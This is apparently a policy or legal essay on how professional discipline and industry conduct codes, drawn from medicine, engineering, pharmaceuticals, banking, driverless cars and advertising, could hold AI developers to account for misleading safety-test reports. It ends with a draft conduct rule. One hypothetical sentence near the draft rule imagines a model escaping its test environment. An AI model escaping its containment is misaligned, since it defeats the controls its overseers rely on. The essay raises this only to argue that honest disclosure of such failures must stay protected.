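The case of the British doctor Andrew Wakefield shows how professional discipline works. In 1998 he was a senior author of a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, autism and bowel disease. He told a press conference that he could no longer support giving the vaccine, and fewer parents had their children vaccinated afterwards, according to the Law Society Gazette.

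The process starts with a code. By 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, required them in its guidance, *Good Medical Practice*, to conduct research with honesty and integrity. The charge was "serious professional misconduct", which has no fixed definition. A panel compares the doctor's conduct with what the profession's rules and standards ordinarily require.

A patient, colleague or member of the public can complain to the regulator, which gathers records and decides whether there is a case to answer. The General Medical Council acted after reporting by the journalist Brian Deer. Its screening committee referred charges against Andrew Wakefield and two colleagues, John Walker-Smith and Simon Murch, to a full panel in October 2004, according to the High Court's judgment in *Walker-Smith v General Medical Council* (2012).

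The General Medical Council's *Fitness to Practise Panel Hearing* (2010) records that Wakefield's hearing opened in July 2007 before three doctors and two lay members, advised by a lawyer. In its notice of the hearing, the Council wrote that it does not arbitrate between competing scientific theories. The panel therefore had to decide how Wakefield had conducted and described his research, not whether the vaccine causes autism. An AI tribunal could similarly find that an engineer had misreported a test without deciding how dangerous the model was.

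The regulator has to prove the facts. The panel that heard Wakefield's case had to be sure of them, as a criminal court would. Panels for British doctors and English solicitors have since adopted the civil standard, under which a fact need only be more likely than not. Most American states require "clear and convincing" evidence against a lawyer, which falls between the two. A lower standard protects the public better but makes it easier to end an innocent person's career.

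The panel announced its findings of fact in January 2010 and considered misconduct and sanction separately that spring. According to the General Medical Council's *Determination on Serious Professional Misconduct (SPM) and sanction* (2010), it found that Wakefield had dishonestly failed to say that the children in the paper were part of a project to investigate a suspected new syndrome after vaccination. The paper also implied that the children had been routinely referred to the hospital for bowel symptoms, but some had no reported history of them or had been referred with Wakefield's help. Readers would have thought the pattern more surprising than it was. Wakefield later had two chances to correct this, in a published letter and at a Medical Research Council meeting, and answered dishonestly both times.

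The panel then considered the possible sanctions from mildest to most severe, so it had to explain why each lighter one was not enough. It rejected a reprimand because its findings were so numerous and serious. It rejected conditions on Wakefield's registration because conditions must be practical, verifiable and aimed at a particular shortcoming, which suits a doctor who needs retraining better than one who has been dishonest. It then ordered his removal from the register, calling this "the only sanction that is appropriate" (Kmietowicz, 2010, *Wakefield is struck off for the “serious and wide-ranging findings against him”*). The panel had also found that he carried out invasive research on children without ethical approval, so we cannot tell from this case what sanction he would have received for the misleading paper alone.

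Wakefield had 28 days to appeal before his removal took effect. The panel also struck off Walker-Smith, but on appeal the High Court quashed that decision in 2012 because the panel had not reasoned adequately about the evidence. A regulator that rushes or omits its reasons may therefore lose on appeal even after years of work.

The Wakefield case took twelve years from the paper to the sanction. An AI model would have been obsolete for a decade by then. A tribunal for AI engineers would need to work much faster, or at least be able to suspend someone while it investigated.

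The names of the sanctions vary between professions, but most use a ladder like this one. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Sanction | What it does | When it might suit an AI engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or warning | Tells the member what to do differently, often in private | A tester copies the wrong model version into a report and corrects it the same day |
| Reprimand or censure | Records a finding of misconduct, usually in public | A tester fails to check whether outside experts saw the final model |
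| Conditions | Let the member work under supervision or after retraining | A team leader repeatedly reports test scores without their uncertainty |
| Suspension | Stops the member from practising for a fixed period | A manager learns that a published result is wrong and delays the correction until after a launch |
| Removal | Ends the right to practise, sometimes with a chance to reapply | A manager invents a test or orders staff to hide a dangerous result |

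### Engineers who reported checks they had not made

Engineering offers a closer parallel to a misleading account of safety testing. In July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people (*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988).

During construction, the steel supplier proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of hanging both from the roof. This change doubled the load on the connections holding up the upper walkway. An architect asked the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, whether the new design was sound. Duncan said it was, without having done the calculations needed to know.

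He and his superior, Jack Gillum, had another chance to find the problem when part of the lobby's roof collapsed before the hotel opened. The owner paid their firm to check the design of the whole lobby. Gillum promised that he would "personally look at every connection in the hotel". In their report the engineers wrote that they had checked the suspended walkways and "found them to be satisfactory", but they had checked only the roof steel.

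After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, and of misconduct for misrepresenting the safety of the structure or the checks they had made. The licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld its decision. No court convicted either man of a crime. The connections did breach the city's building code, but the commission could find misconduct in the false assurances without relying on the code.

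The engineers argued that the term "gross negligence" in the licensing law was unconstitutionally vague. The court disagreed, reasoning that legislators can't list every improper act in advance and that licensing laws exist to protect the public rather than to punish. It noted that Missouri courts had already accepted phrases such as "misconduct or dishonesty". A code for AI engineers could therefore use general terms to ban misleading accounts of testing. But the court presumed that any licensed engineer knows the duty to take proper care, and it is less clear what a court could presume every AI tester knows.

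### What AI development lacks

Discipline hurts mainly because the member can lose a licence. Without one, Duncan could not do the same job for another firm in Missouri. An AI engineer needs no licence, so one expelled from a professional society could immediately start work for a rival developer. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but most software engineers did not need the licence. Only 81 people took the exam in five sittings, and the boards dropped it in 2019.

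A profession must also identify its members. This may be easier in AI than it looks, because few people train the most advanced models. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) cites 2019 estimates ranging from 22,000 highly trained specialists to 300,000 researchers and practitioners. Deciding which jobs count is harder, because a system card may combine the work of biologists, programmers, lawyers and publicists. A licence that covered only the people who train models would miss most of those who describe the tests.

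The third requirement is a shared standard for testing. Developers still disagree about how long testers should work, how many attempts they should make and what score should cause alarm. Choi considers AI model testing more orderly than ordinary software testing, because testers can measure how well a model fits its data, but he concludes that it is not yet a mature science. Without a shared standard, a panel would struggle to discipline an engineer for choosing one reasonable test over another.

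A profession of AI specialists would find it much easier to discipline a member for misreporting a safety test than for running it badly. Hardly any specialist would defend telling customers that experts had tested a model without mentioning that they had tested an earlier version. The profession could therefore agree on a code for reporting tests before it agreed on how to run them.

### Proposals to make AI engineering a profession

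The most detailed proposal is *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, in which the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) argues that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence. Congress would create a federal board of practitioners and members of the public to define the profession, set qualifications and, with professional associations, write technical and ethical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a tribunal, whose penalties might include training, censure, fines and loss of the licence. Academic and open-source researchers could work without a licence.

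The idea has attracted some attention outside law schools. A witness mentioned the paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. The surgeon Dana Suskind made a similar appeal in her *TIME* article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (2025). An oath alone would do little, but Sharma's version would come with a licence that the board could revoke.

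Her proposal has an important gap on safety claims, because it leaves the board to decide whether "AI engineering" includes testing a model. If the board excluded testing, a red-teamer would not need a licence and so could not lose one for falsifying a result.

Bryan Choi, also a law professor, is more cautious. He is mainly concerned with how courts should treat developers who are sued over harm. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, while in a malpractice case it decides only whether a professional departed from the field's customary practice. Choi would reserve this more deferential treatment for occupations that meet three conditions: the work requires subjective judgment, it carries a high risk of bad outcomes even when done competently, and society depends on it.

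He has argued that software developers qualify, but considers the people who build AI models a less clear case. Much of their work follows established mathematics, and he doubted in 2024 that society yet depended on AI services. For the time being he prefers strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. He also finds it odd to trust a field to govern itself when many of its leaders say self-governance can't work.

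Malpractice law would be a poor response to a misleading system card. It compensates people for harm, and in the running example no one has yet been harmed. If most developers published only their best results, that custom might also help a developer defend doing the same. A disciplinary rule like 8.4(c) fits the problem better because it requires neither an injured person nor a departure from custom.

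### Objections to licensing AI engineers

Critics of licensing point to the lack of agreed standards. Sharma accepts that the existing standards, from the US standards agency NIST and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), are "threadbare" compared with medical guidelines. She replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid the worst conduct before it has agreed on the rest. Her reply is persuasive about dishonest reporting but weaker about technical choices, because a board might make today's methods mandatory just as better ones appear.

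Another objection is that many people work on each model, so a panel may be unable to tell who is responsible. Engineers solved this problem with the professional seal. Gillum had sealed the Hyatt drawings, and the commission held him responsible for Duncan's work as well as for his own failure to review it. Sharma would likewise hold the person who gives final approval to an AI model responsible for everything from training data to red-teaming.

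A narrower seal would be fairer for a system card. One named person could certify that the card matched the test records, which would give them a strong reason to read those records. But the developer would have to give that person access to every record and the right to refuse to sign. Otherwise it could assign the job to a junior employee, hide the worst results from them and let them take the blame.

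The most serious objection is probably that employees would be punished for their executives' statements. A chief executive who exaggerates a test in an interview may not be an engineer and would have no licence to lose. Sharma replies that a licence gives employees a reason to resist, just as a hospital can't make a doctor see so many patients that care becomes unsafe. If the developer fired an engineer who resisted, any licensed replacement would have to follow the same rules.

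The reply works only if the law requires a licence for the job. Even then, it helps with documents engineers must sign, but not with an interview they first see on television. A fair code would discipline an engineer only for statements they made, approved or knowingly helped to make misleading. It would leave the executive to consumer law or to rules that bind the company. Professional rules can sometimes bind an organisation too. New York's version of Rule 8.4, for example, binds "a lawyer or law firm", according to NYIPLA's *Rule 8.4*.

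Licensing can also serve the people who already have licences. Sharma concedes that professions have kept out competitors and gone easy on their own members, and that American medical boards often lack the staff to monitor doctors. She recommends generous funding, public proceedings and a board split equally between practitioners and non-practitioners, and suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the FTC. These safeguards would help, but independent judges would still be hard to find in a small field where most experts work for a few developers.

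### Whether ethics codes change behaviour

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations that raised ethical problems (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). Telling some of them to consider the ACM's code of ethics made no observable difference to their answers.

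The study shows that reminding people of a code may achieve nothing, but nobody in it risked a penalty. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined the results of many earlier studies of workplaces more generally. It found no detectable effect from having a code of conduct, but employees made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced one. Much of this evidence is correlational, and well-run organisations may be more likely to enforce their codes. Still, it suggests that a developer or profession should spend less effort on wording an oath and more on investigating complaints.

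### What computing societies can enforce

The two main computing societies already forbid the conduct in the running example. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires members to disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate people, and treats deliberately misleading claims as violations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) requires members to be honest and realistic in claims based on data, and to acknowledge and correct errors.

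Anyone can report a member to the ACM or the IEEE. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, and the IEEE can censure, suspend or expel one. Expulsion could embarrass a researcher who values the society's awards and conferences. But neither society can fine a developer, demand its test records or stop an expelled member from working in AI, and neither can discipline an engineer who never joined.

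The ACM has resisted stronger powers. In 1999 its council opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that this was premature and would not make software more reliable. That argument was about competence, and a licence might do little to prevent programming errors. It is weaker against a duty to report tests honestly, because an engineer can do that without knowing how to build a perfect system.

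## Conduct rules that already bind companies

The computing societies can't discipline an AI company, partly because AI companies don't belong to them. In several other industries, companies themselves must follow a conduct code, and the body that enforces it can act without showing that a company broke a specific law. That body's power may come from the company's membership of a trade association, its registration with a regulator, its operating licence or, in advertising, the cooperation of the media that carry adverts.

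### The British drug industry's code

British drug companies have had a code of practice since 1958. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) makes compliance a condition of membership, and over sixty non-members have also agreed to follow it, so the code covers nearly every drug company in the country. ABPI (2024) says the code goes further than UK law. Its broadest rule, Clause 2, forbids companies to do anything that would "bring discredit upon, or reduce confidence in, the pharmaceutical industry" (PMCPA, *Clause 2 Upholding Confidence in the Industry*). The clause is reserved for serious cases, such as endangering patients or paying doctors to prescribe a drug.

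The code also has rules on claims, and many of them would suit a system card. A company must not mislead by implication, exaggeration or undue emphasis, and must be able to substantiate its claims. It can't call a drug "safe" without qualification, or even refer to its "proven safety". If it claims that a drug halves a risk, it must also give the absolute risk, because halving a risk of two in a million helps hardly anyone. An AI developer that says it halved successful attacks on its safeguards should likewise have to say whether the rate fell from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

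Anyone can complain to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), a division of the ABPI that operates independently of it. At least two members of its panel decide whether a breach is more likely than not. Either side can appeal to the Appeal Board, where independent members, such as doctors, pharmacists and a patients' representative, must outnumber drug company executives, according to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*. A company that loses must pay a charge, accept a published report of the case and promise to stop the conduct. In serious cases the Appeal Board can impose increasingly severe sanctions, much like those the professions use, from audits and public reprimands to a recommendation that the ABPI suspend or expel the company.

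Under some conduct rules, a company is responsible for what its staff do, even when they disobey instructions. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would be responsible if its chief executive exaggerated a safety test in an interview, even if the executive was not a licensed engineer.

### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

In June 2021 the PMCPA began investigating a LinkedIn post that offered health professionals a free course on weight management. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had sponsored the course, which featured its weight-loss drug Saxenda. The company had also paid for a document that allows staff such as pharmacists to supply the drug without an individual prescription. According to the PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3525/6/21 Complainant v Novo Nordisk* (2025), the complainant alleged that the post did not make Novo Nordisk's role clear and that the free document was an inducement to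 prescribe.

Novo Nordisk accepted two breaches, appealed against the rest and lost. In the PMCPA's *Public Reprimand Novo Nordisk 3525*, the Appeal Board described a large promotional campaign that the company had knowingly paid for and disguised. The board worried that the training gave an unbalanced picture of Saxenda's side effects compared with those of rival drugs. It thought the breaches were more serious because the company had not recognised that its conduct broke the code. UK law restricts inducements to prescribe, so some of that conduct may also have been illegal, but the PMCPA did not have to prove that.

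After an audit, the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk for two years in March 2023. It was only the eighth such sanction in 40 years. The company lost its place on the association's board and its access to briefings, but it remained bound by the code. To return, it had to send quarterly progress reports and show clear improvement in two further audits. The ABPI restored the company's full membership when the two years ended.

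Novo Nordisk could keep selling all its drugs during the suspension. In September 2023 it became Europe's most valuable listed company, largely because of demand for its diabetes and weight-loss treatments. Most of that demand came from outside Britain, so the company's growth doesn't prove that the suspension had no effect, but it could clearly prosper while suspended from the ABPI. A complaint received in 2024, while the suspension was still in force, led to another ruling against the company under Clause 2, though the conduct in that case may have taken place earlier.

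### Barclays and the principles that bind banks

Membership of the ABPI is voluntary, but a bank can't operate in Britain without authorisation from a regulator, which lists it on a public register. The bank must then follow the Principles for Businesses, a short list of general duties that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now enforces. For example, a firm must act with integrity and communicate with clients in a way that is "clear, fair and not misleading". The FCA can fine a firm for breaching a principle even if the firm has complied with every detailed rule.

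The Barclays case shows why this is useful. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate, calculated from banks' own estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. During the financial crisis, Barclays submitted estimates that were too low because its senior managers feared that high ones would make the bank look weak in the press. It had also adjusted its figures at the request of traders who stood to profit. Submitting the estimates was not a regulated activity, and Britain did not make manipulating a benchmark a specific crime until 2013. But in 2012 the FCA's predecessor fined Barclays £59.5 million for breaching the principles, including one on proper standards of market conduct. Barclays had also broken American law, and US authorities made it pay a further $360 million.

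The Barclays case is similar to that of a misleading system card. Barclays published a reassuring number about its borrowing costs that outsiders could not check, and the regulator could recognise that the number was dishonest without a rule on how to estimate those costs. A regulator of AI developers could similarly punish a company for hiding a failed test, even if no one had yet agreed on the best way to run that test.

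Banks have argued that general principles are unfair because a firm can't tell in advance what they require. In *British Bankers' Association v Financial Services Authority* (2011), they objected to the regulator's use of its principles to judge past sales of payment insurance when it already had detailed rules on selling. The High Court ruled against them, holding that the detailed rules added to the principles and did not replace them. The banks' worry is reasonable when a principle concerns competence, because honest firms may disagree about what competence requires, but it is weaker when a firm knows a fact that contradicts its public statements.

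The American equivalent is Rule 2010 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that nearly all US stockbroking firms must join. The rule requires "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". When FINRA brings a case under this rule alone, it generally has to show that the firm acted unethically or in bad faith, which protects a firm that made an honest mistake. FINRA often cites the rule alongside narrower ones, as it did in 2021 when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers false or misleading information. A firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court.

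### The licence that Cruise lost

California can suspend a driverless car company's permits if it finds the cars unsafe or if the company has "misrepresented any information" related to the safety of its technology. The rule does not mention intent. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited both grounds when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

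According to the DMV, Cruise showed DMV officials video of the collision at a meeting the next day, but not the part in which the car started moving again with the woman underneath. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that the company's staff had tried to play all of it but had internet problems, and had not told the officials about the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials.

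If that is right, Cruise's staff behaved much like the developer in the running example. They knew an important fact, let their audience form a reassuring impression and did not correct it. The DMV could act within weeks because it did not have to prove intent. Cruise's conduct also broke the law. Over a year later, the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. If the DMV had waited for prosecutors, the cars would have stayed on the road in the meantime.

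The suspension also hurt Cruise far more than the fines. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle a case about the same omissions with California's other regulator of driverless taxis, the Public Utilities Commission. Losing its permits led it to halt driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Other causes contributed, including the cost of the business and the accident itself.

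Such a powerful sanction is hard to use proportionately. If an AI regulator's only option were to take a model off the market, it might leave most misleading system cards unpunished because hospitals and schools that relied on the model would suffer too. The DMV also considered the cars unsafe, so the case does not show that it would have suspended the permits over the video alone. California has no equivalent permit for AI models.

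### Advertisers that ignore their regulator

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is a private body, funded by a levy on advertising, that can't fine anyone. Its code for non-broadcast adverts forbids misleading claims and requires advertisers to hold evidence for objective claims before they publish them. If someone complains, the advertiser must produce the evidence, and the ASA can uphold the complaint if the advertiser has none. This requirement would help an outsider who doubts a developer's claim about testing but has no access to the test log.

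The ASA publishes its rulings and can ask newspapers, websites and search engines to refuse an offending advert. It can refer an advertiser that still won't comply to a public authority. In December 2011 the ASA referred the discount website Groupon to the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer protection agency, after finding 48 breaches of the advertising code in 11 months. The agency investigated and in March 2012 obtained formal undertakings from Groupon to change its practices. The agency could have asked a court to enforce these undertakings.

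The ASA also works on a large scale. In 2025 it received 41,510 complaints covering 26,258 cases, according to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*. It no longer relies mainly on complaints. Its AI-assisted monitoring scanned nearly 60 million online adverts, according to *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025 smarter proactive advertising regulation*, a summary by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Similar software could search developers' web pages for claims about testing, though a person would still have to compare those claims with the test records.

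An AI developer that ran an advert in Britain claiming "independent experts proved our model safe" would already have to justify the claim to the Advertising Standards Authority. A technical system card might fall outside the advertising code, even if the advert was based on it.

### Whether industry codes change behaviour

The best evidence on the drug code is *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015), which covers every complaint and ruling under the British and Swedish industry codes from 2004 to 2012. Regulators found breaches in 597 British cases and 536 Swedish ones, more than one a week in each country. Misleading promotion was the most common offence.

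Many companies kept breaking the rules after being caught. Seven had more than ten serious violations each, including Pfizer, Bayer and GlaxoSmithKline. Zetterqvist and colleagues also read all 40 serious rulings on diabetes and urological drugs and found that nine involved a company breaking a promise it had made after an earlier ruling. Bayer, for example, kept making claims about how quickly its impotence drug Levitra worked, despite three successive rulings against the company.

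From 2009 to 2012 the charges were tiny relative to drug sales, at about €51 per €1 million of sales in Britain and €140 in Sweden. Drug companies in the United States spent an estimated 9% of sales on promotion in 2010, or €90,000 per €1 million. The PMCPA says its charges are "not fines" because they are meant to help cover its costs. In 2025 it charged members £5,000 for each matter on which they accepted an adverse ruling and £13,000 for each on which they appealed and lost. If an AI body charged the same amounts and found the developer in the running example at fault on three matters, the developer could accept the rulings and pay £15,000, plus £4,000 towards advertising the breach if it was serious.

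The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how companies would have behaved without a code. It also can't measure misconduct that nobody noticed. Swedish rulings fell by 23% over the period, but the number of promotional items that companies submitted for inspection fell by 41%, so rulings per item rose by about 30%. The fall in rulings may therefore reflect less advertising rather than better conduct.

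Sweden and Britain also found breaches in different ways. Swedish companies had to send their promotional material to an examiner, whose checks led to 47% of all complaints. The British authority started only two cases from its own monitoring in nine years, but it received 45 complaints from current or former industry employees, while Sweden received none. One possible reason is that Britain normally keeps complainants' names confidential. An AI body would need both methods, because an examiner can check every document but only an employee may know about a test that the company left out.

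Anonymous complaints are harder to pursue. In 2025 the PMCPA could not contact the people behind 65 of its 262 complaints, and it sent only 19 of those 65 to its panel. A confidential channel that lets the investigator ask questions would work better than an unsigned letter.

*Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* counted only 47 complaints in Canada over ten years, 40 of them from competitors, and considered this consistent with a system designed to keep competition fair rather than to improve companies' ethics. Rival AI developers would also be well placed to spot a suspicious test result, but they would have little reason to complain about a practice they all shared, such as giving outside experts too little time.

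Evidence from the chemical industry is even less encouraging. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main US chemical trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used federal pollution data on more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996 to compare members' plants with those of other chemical companies. It found no evidence that members cut their emissions faster, and some evidence that they cut them more slowly. At the time, the programme did not require outside audits or punish members that fell short.

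Later work with different statistical methods supports part of this finding. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But in a companion study they found that members had fewer accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion does great harm to the company itself, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. A misleading safety claim is more like pollution, because the developer gets the sales while people who read the claim bear most of the risk. A voluntary code without penalties would therefore probably do little to prevent such claims.

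### A draft rule for AI developers

A conduct rule on safety claims could borrow the drug code's wording on misleading claims, the advertising code's demand for evidence and the Swedish practice of routine inspection. It might read as follows:

1. A developer must not publish or repeat an account of safety testing that would leave a reasonable reader with a materially false belief, whether through a statement or an omission.
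2. A developer that cites a test must identify the model version, the testers, the time they had, the state of the safeguards, and the number of attempts and successes. It must also disclose any result it knows of that contradicts the impression it gives.
3. Before publishing a claim, a developer must hold records that support it. It must keep those records for five years and show them to the enforcing body on request.
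4. A developer that learns that its account is misleading must correct it within the deadlines of the model correction duty.
5. A developer is responsible for what its executives, staff and contractors say about its testing on its behalf.
6. A developer never breaks this rule by publishing an accurate and complete account of a test, however badly it reflects on the developer or the industry.

The sixth provision deliberately departs from Clause 2, which bans reducing confidence in the industry. That ban makes sense for drug companies that bribe doctors, but in AI it could silence the most honest developer. Suppose a company reported that its model had escaped a test environment and that rival models would probably do the same. The report would reduce confidence in the industry, and rivals could try to use a copy of Clause 2 to punish the company for publishing it.

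The developer in the running example would breach the first two provisions. It let readers believe that experts had examined the model on sale, and it left out the experts' two-day limit and the 12 successful attacks by its own staff. Once it cited the experts' test, the second provision required it to disclose the results that contradicted its reassuring message, even if it had never promised a complete report. It would not have breached the rule if it had published nothing about testing, so the rule complements a legal duty to disclose but can't replace one.

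The rule would need an examiner who regularly checked system cards against test logs, since readers can't complain about results that a developer has hidden. The work looks manageable. If 20 developers each released five major models a year, the examiner would check 100 system cards. The PMCPA issued 161 rulings in 2025, with an income of about £2.9 million from its levy and charges. Large AI developers could easily raise that much between them.

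The enforcing body would have to be faster than the PMCPA, which took an average of a year to handle complaints it received in 2024. In that time, a developer might have replaced the model twice. If the examiner found a clear mismatch between a disputed system card and the test log, the body could require a provisional notice on the card within a few weeks and take longer to decide on intent and sanctions.

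### Who could enforce it

The obvious candidate to enforce conduct rules on AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports research, develops good practice on safety and helps its members share information about threats. It does not appear to have published a complaints procedure or any power to investigate members' safety claims or fine members for misleading ones. Its internal rules may allow it to expel a member, as those of many associations do, but an expelled developer could still sell the same models.

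The Forum would also be a poor judge because its members run it for their own benefit. A panel of members would be judging either a direct competitor or a partner, and each member would know that its own system card might be judged next. The British drug industry has faced a similar difficulty. Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years* noted that the ABPI's former president was a senior manager at Novo Nordisk. The ABPI suspended the company anyway, but outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the connection had affected the terms.

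The ABPI has rules that limit this risk. A director whose company is involved in a case can't take part in the decision. The ABPI's board must also accept the Appeal Board's recommendation to suspend or expel a company unless the recommendation contains an error or is clearly disproportionate. An AI body could go further and exclude developers' current employees from its panels. It would still need people who understood the tests, but they could give technical advice without having a vote.

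A new independent body would therefore be better than the Forum. Developers would pay for it through a levy and sign a contract giving it power to inspect their records, publish findings and impose charges large enough to hurt them financially. Those charges should go to a public fund, because a body funded by them would have a financial reason to find breaches. Most of the body's members would need to come from outside the industry, and developers would need a right of appeal.

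The main weakness of any such contract is that a developer that expected to lose could resign before the ruling. FINRA can still bring a complaint against a firm for two years after it resigns, and an AI contract could include the same term. Under the British drug code, if a company refuses to accept the PMCPA's jurisdiction, the PMCPA passes the complaint to the UK's medicines regulator, which has legal powers over drug advertising.

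An AI body could likewise refer a defiant developer to the FTC or a state attorney general. A developer that had advertised its compliance with the code might then face a deception claim for breaking it. But these authorities would be free to ignore the referral, and there might be no law that covers the statement. A drug company that leaves the PMCPA's system knows it will answer to another regulator, whereas many AI developers would have no specific regulator to answer to.

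Lawmakers could change that by requiring any company that sells AI models above a modest size to register with an approved body, as US law in effect requires of stockbrokers. New York could probably start more cheaply, because the office created by its RAISE Act could adopt the draft's second and fourth provisions by rule and test them before anyone built a new institution.

### When competitors punish one another

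A code that companies enforce against their rivals may also break antitrust law, which forbids unreasonable agreements between competitors to restrain trade. Good intentions do not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers therefore could not justify an agreement to delay new models simply by claiming that slower competition would be safer.

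Companies can misuse even a genuine safety standard to harm a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made safety devices for boilers sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange a letter from the society implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople used the letter to win customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leaders had not approved the scheme. An AI association could face the same risk if a member's employee helped write a finding that a rival's safety tests were misleading.

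Expelling a member is not automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not condemn a buying cooperative outright for expelling a shop without a hearing unless the shop showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete. Expelling a developer from a discussion group would therefore carry little legal risk. The risk would be much greater if the members also controlled most of the world's AI chips or cloud computing and agreed to stop supplying the developer.

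The draft rule carries less antitrust risk than a general code of responsible development because it concerns only the accuracy of what developers tell the public. It does not fix prices, limit the size of models or decide when a company may release one. Independent panels and a fair hearing would reduce the risk further, because rivals could not simply vote to punish a competitor. Government supervision can also reduce it, but only if officials actively supervise. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. Although the board was a state agency, the Supreme Court denied it antitrust immunity because the state had not actively supervised it.

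## Whether a corporation can be held to a professional's standard

A conduct code for AI developers would apply to companies much as a medical council's code applies to doctors, and its enforcer could penalise dishonesty that broke no law. Critics object that a company can't be honest or dishonest, that penalties imposed on a company fall on other people, that developers never agreed to a professional's duties, and that the US Constitution protects much of what developers say.

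### Who acts when a company acts

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can act for reasons of its own. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, with a chart of who answers to whom and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. When an act by staff goes through this structure, French argued, "it is proper to describe it as having been done for corporate reasons" (quoted in Hasnas 2012). French concluded that companies are full moral persons, with the rights and duties that other moral persons ordinarily have, but nobody needs to show this much to blame a company for a false report.

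Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a more modest view in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge which is which, and has enough control to act on its judgment. They use a puzzle about voting to support the idea that a group has judgments of its own. Suppose three directors of an AI developer must decide whether to publish a claim that outside experts found no serious concern. The directors agree to publish it only if the experts had enough time and examined the right version.

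| Director | Did the experts have enough time? | Did they examine the right version? | Should we publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors publish the claim if they vote on the first two questions and apply their agreed rule, but not if they vote directly on publication. Under the first procedure, the company therefore endorses a claim that most of its directors think it should not make, so one can't always work out the company's judgment by counting the directors' judgments.

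In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Manuel Velasquez argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does, and that the company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. We might say in the same sense that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. He also thinks a core argument for separate corporate agency rests on an elementary mistake about wholes and parts. For example, a committee can pass a motion that no single member could pass, but it does not follow that anything other than the members passed it.

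Velasquez cites newspaper reports about National Semiconductor, a chipmaker that faked tests on components for the US military. It pleaded guilty in 1984 and paid $1.75 million in penalties, but refused to tell the Defense Department which employees were responsible, insisting that it accepted responsibility as a company. This refusal protected whoever had falsified the records and was unfair to everyone else, including the two workers who, according to one headline, had tried to stop the cheating.

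Velasquez is right that someone always makes the false statement, but this doesn't always tell us whom to blame. In the voting example, two directors thought the company should not make the claim, and the third may have made an honest mistake. The main fault lies in the procedure, which an earlier board may have designed. An enforcing body can order the company to change the procedure, whereas punishing any one director would leave it in place.

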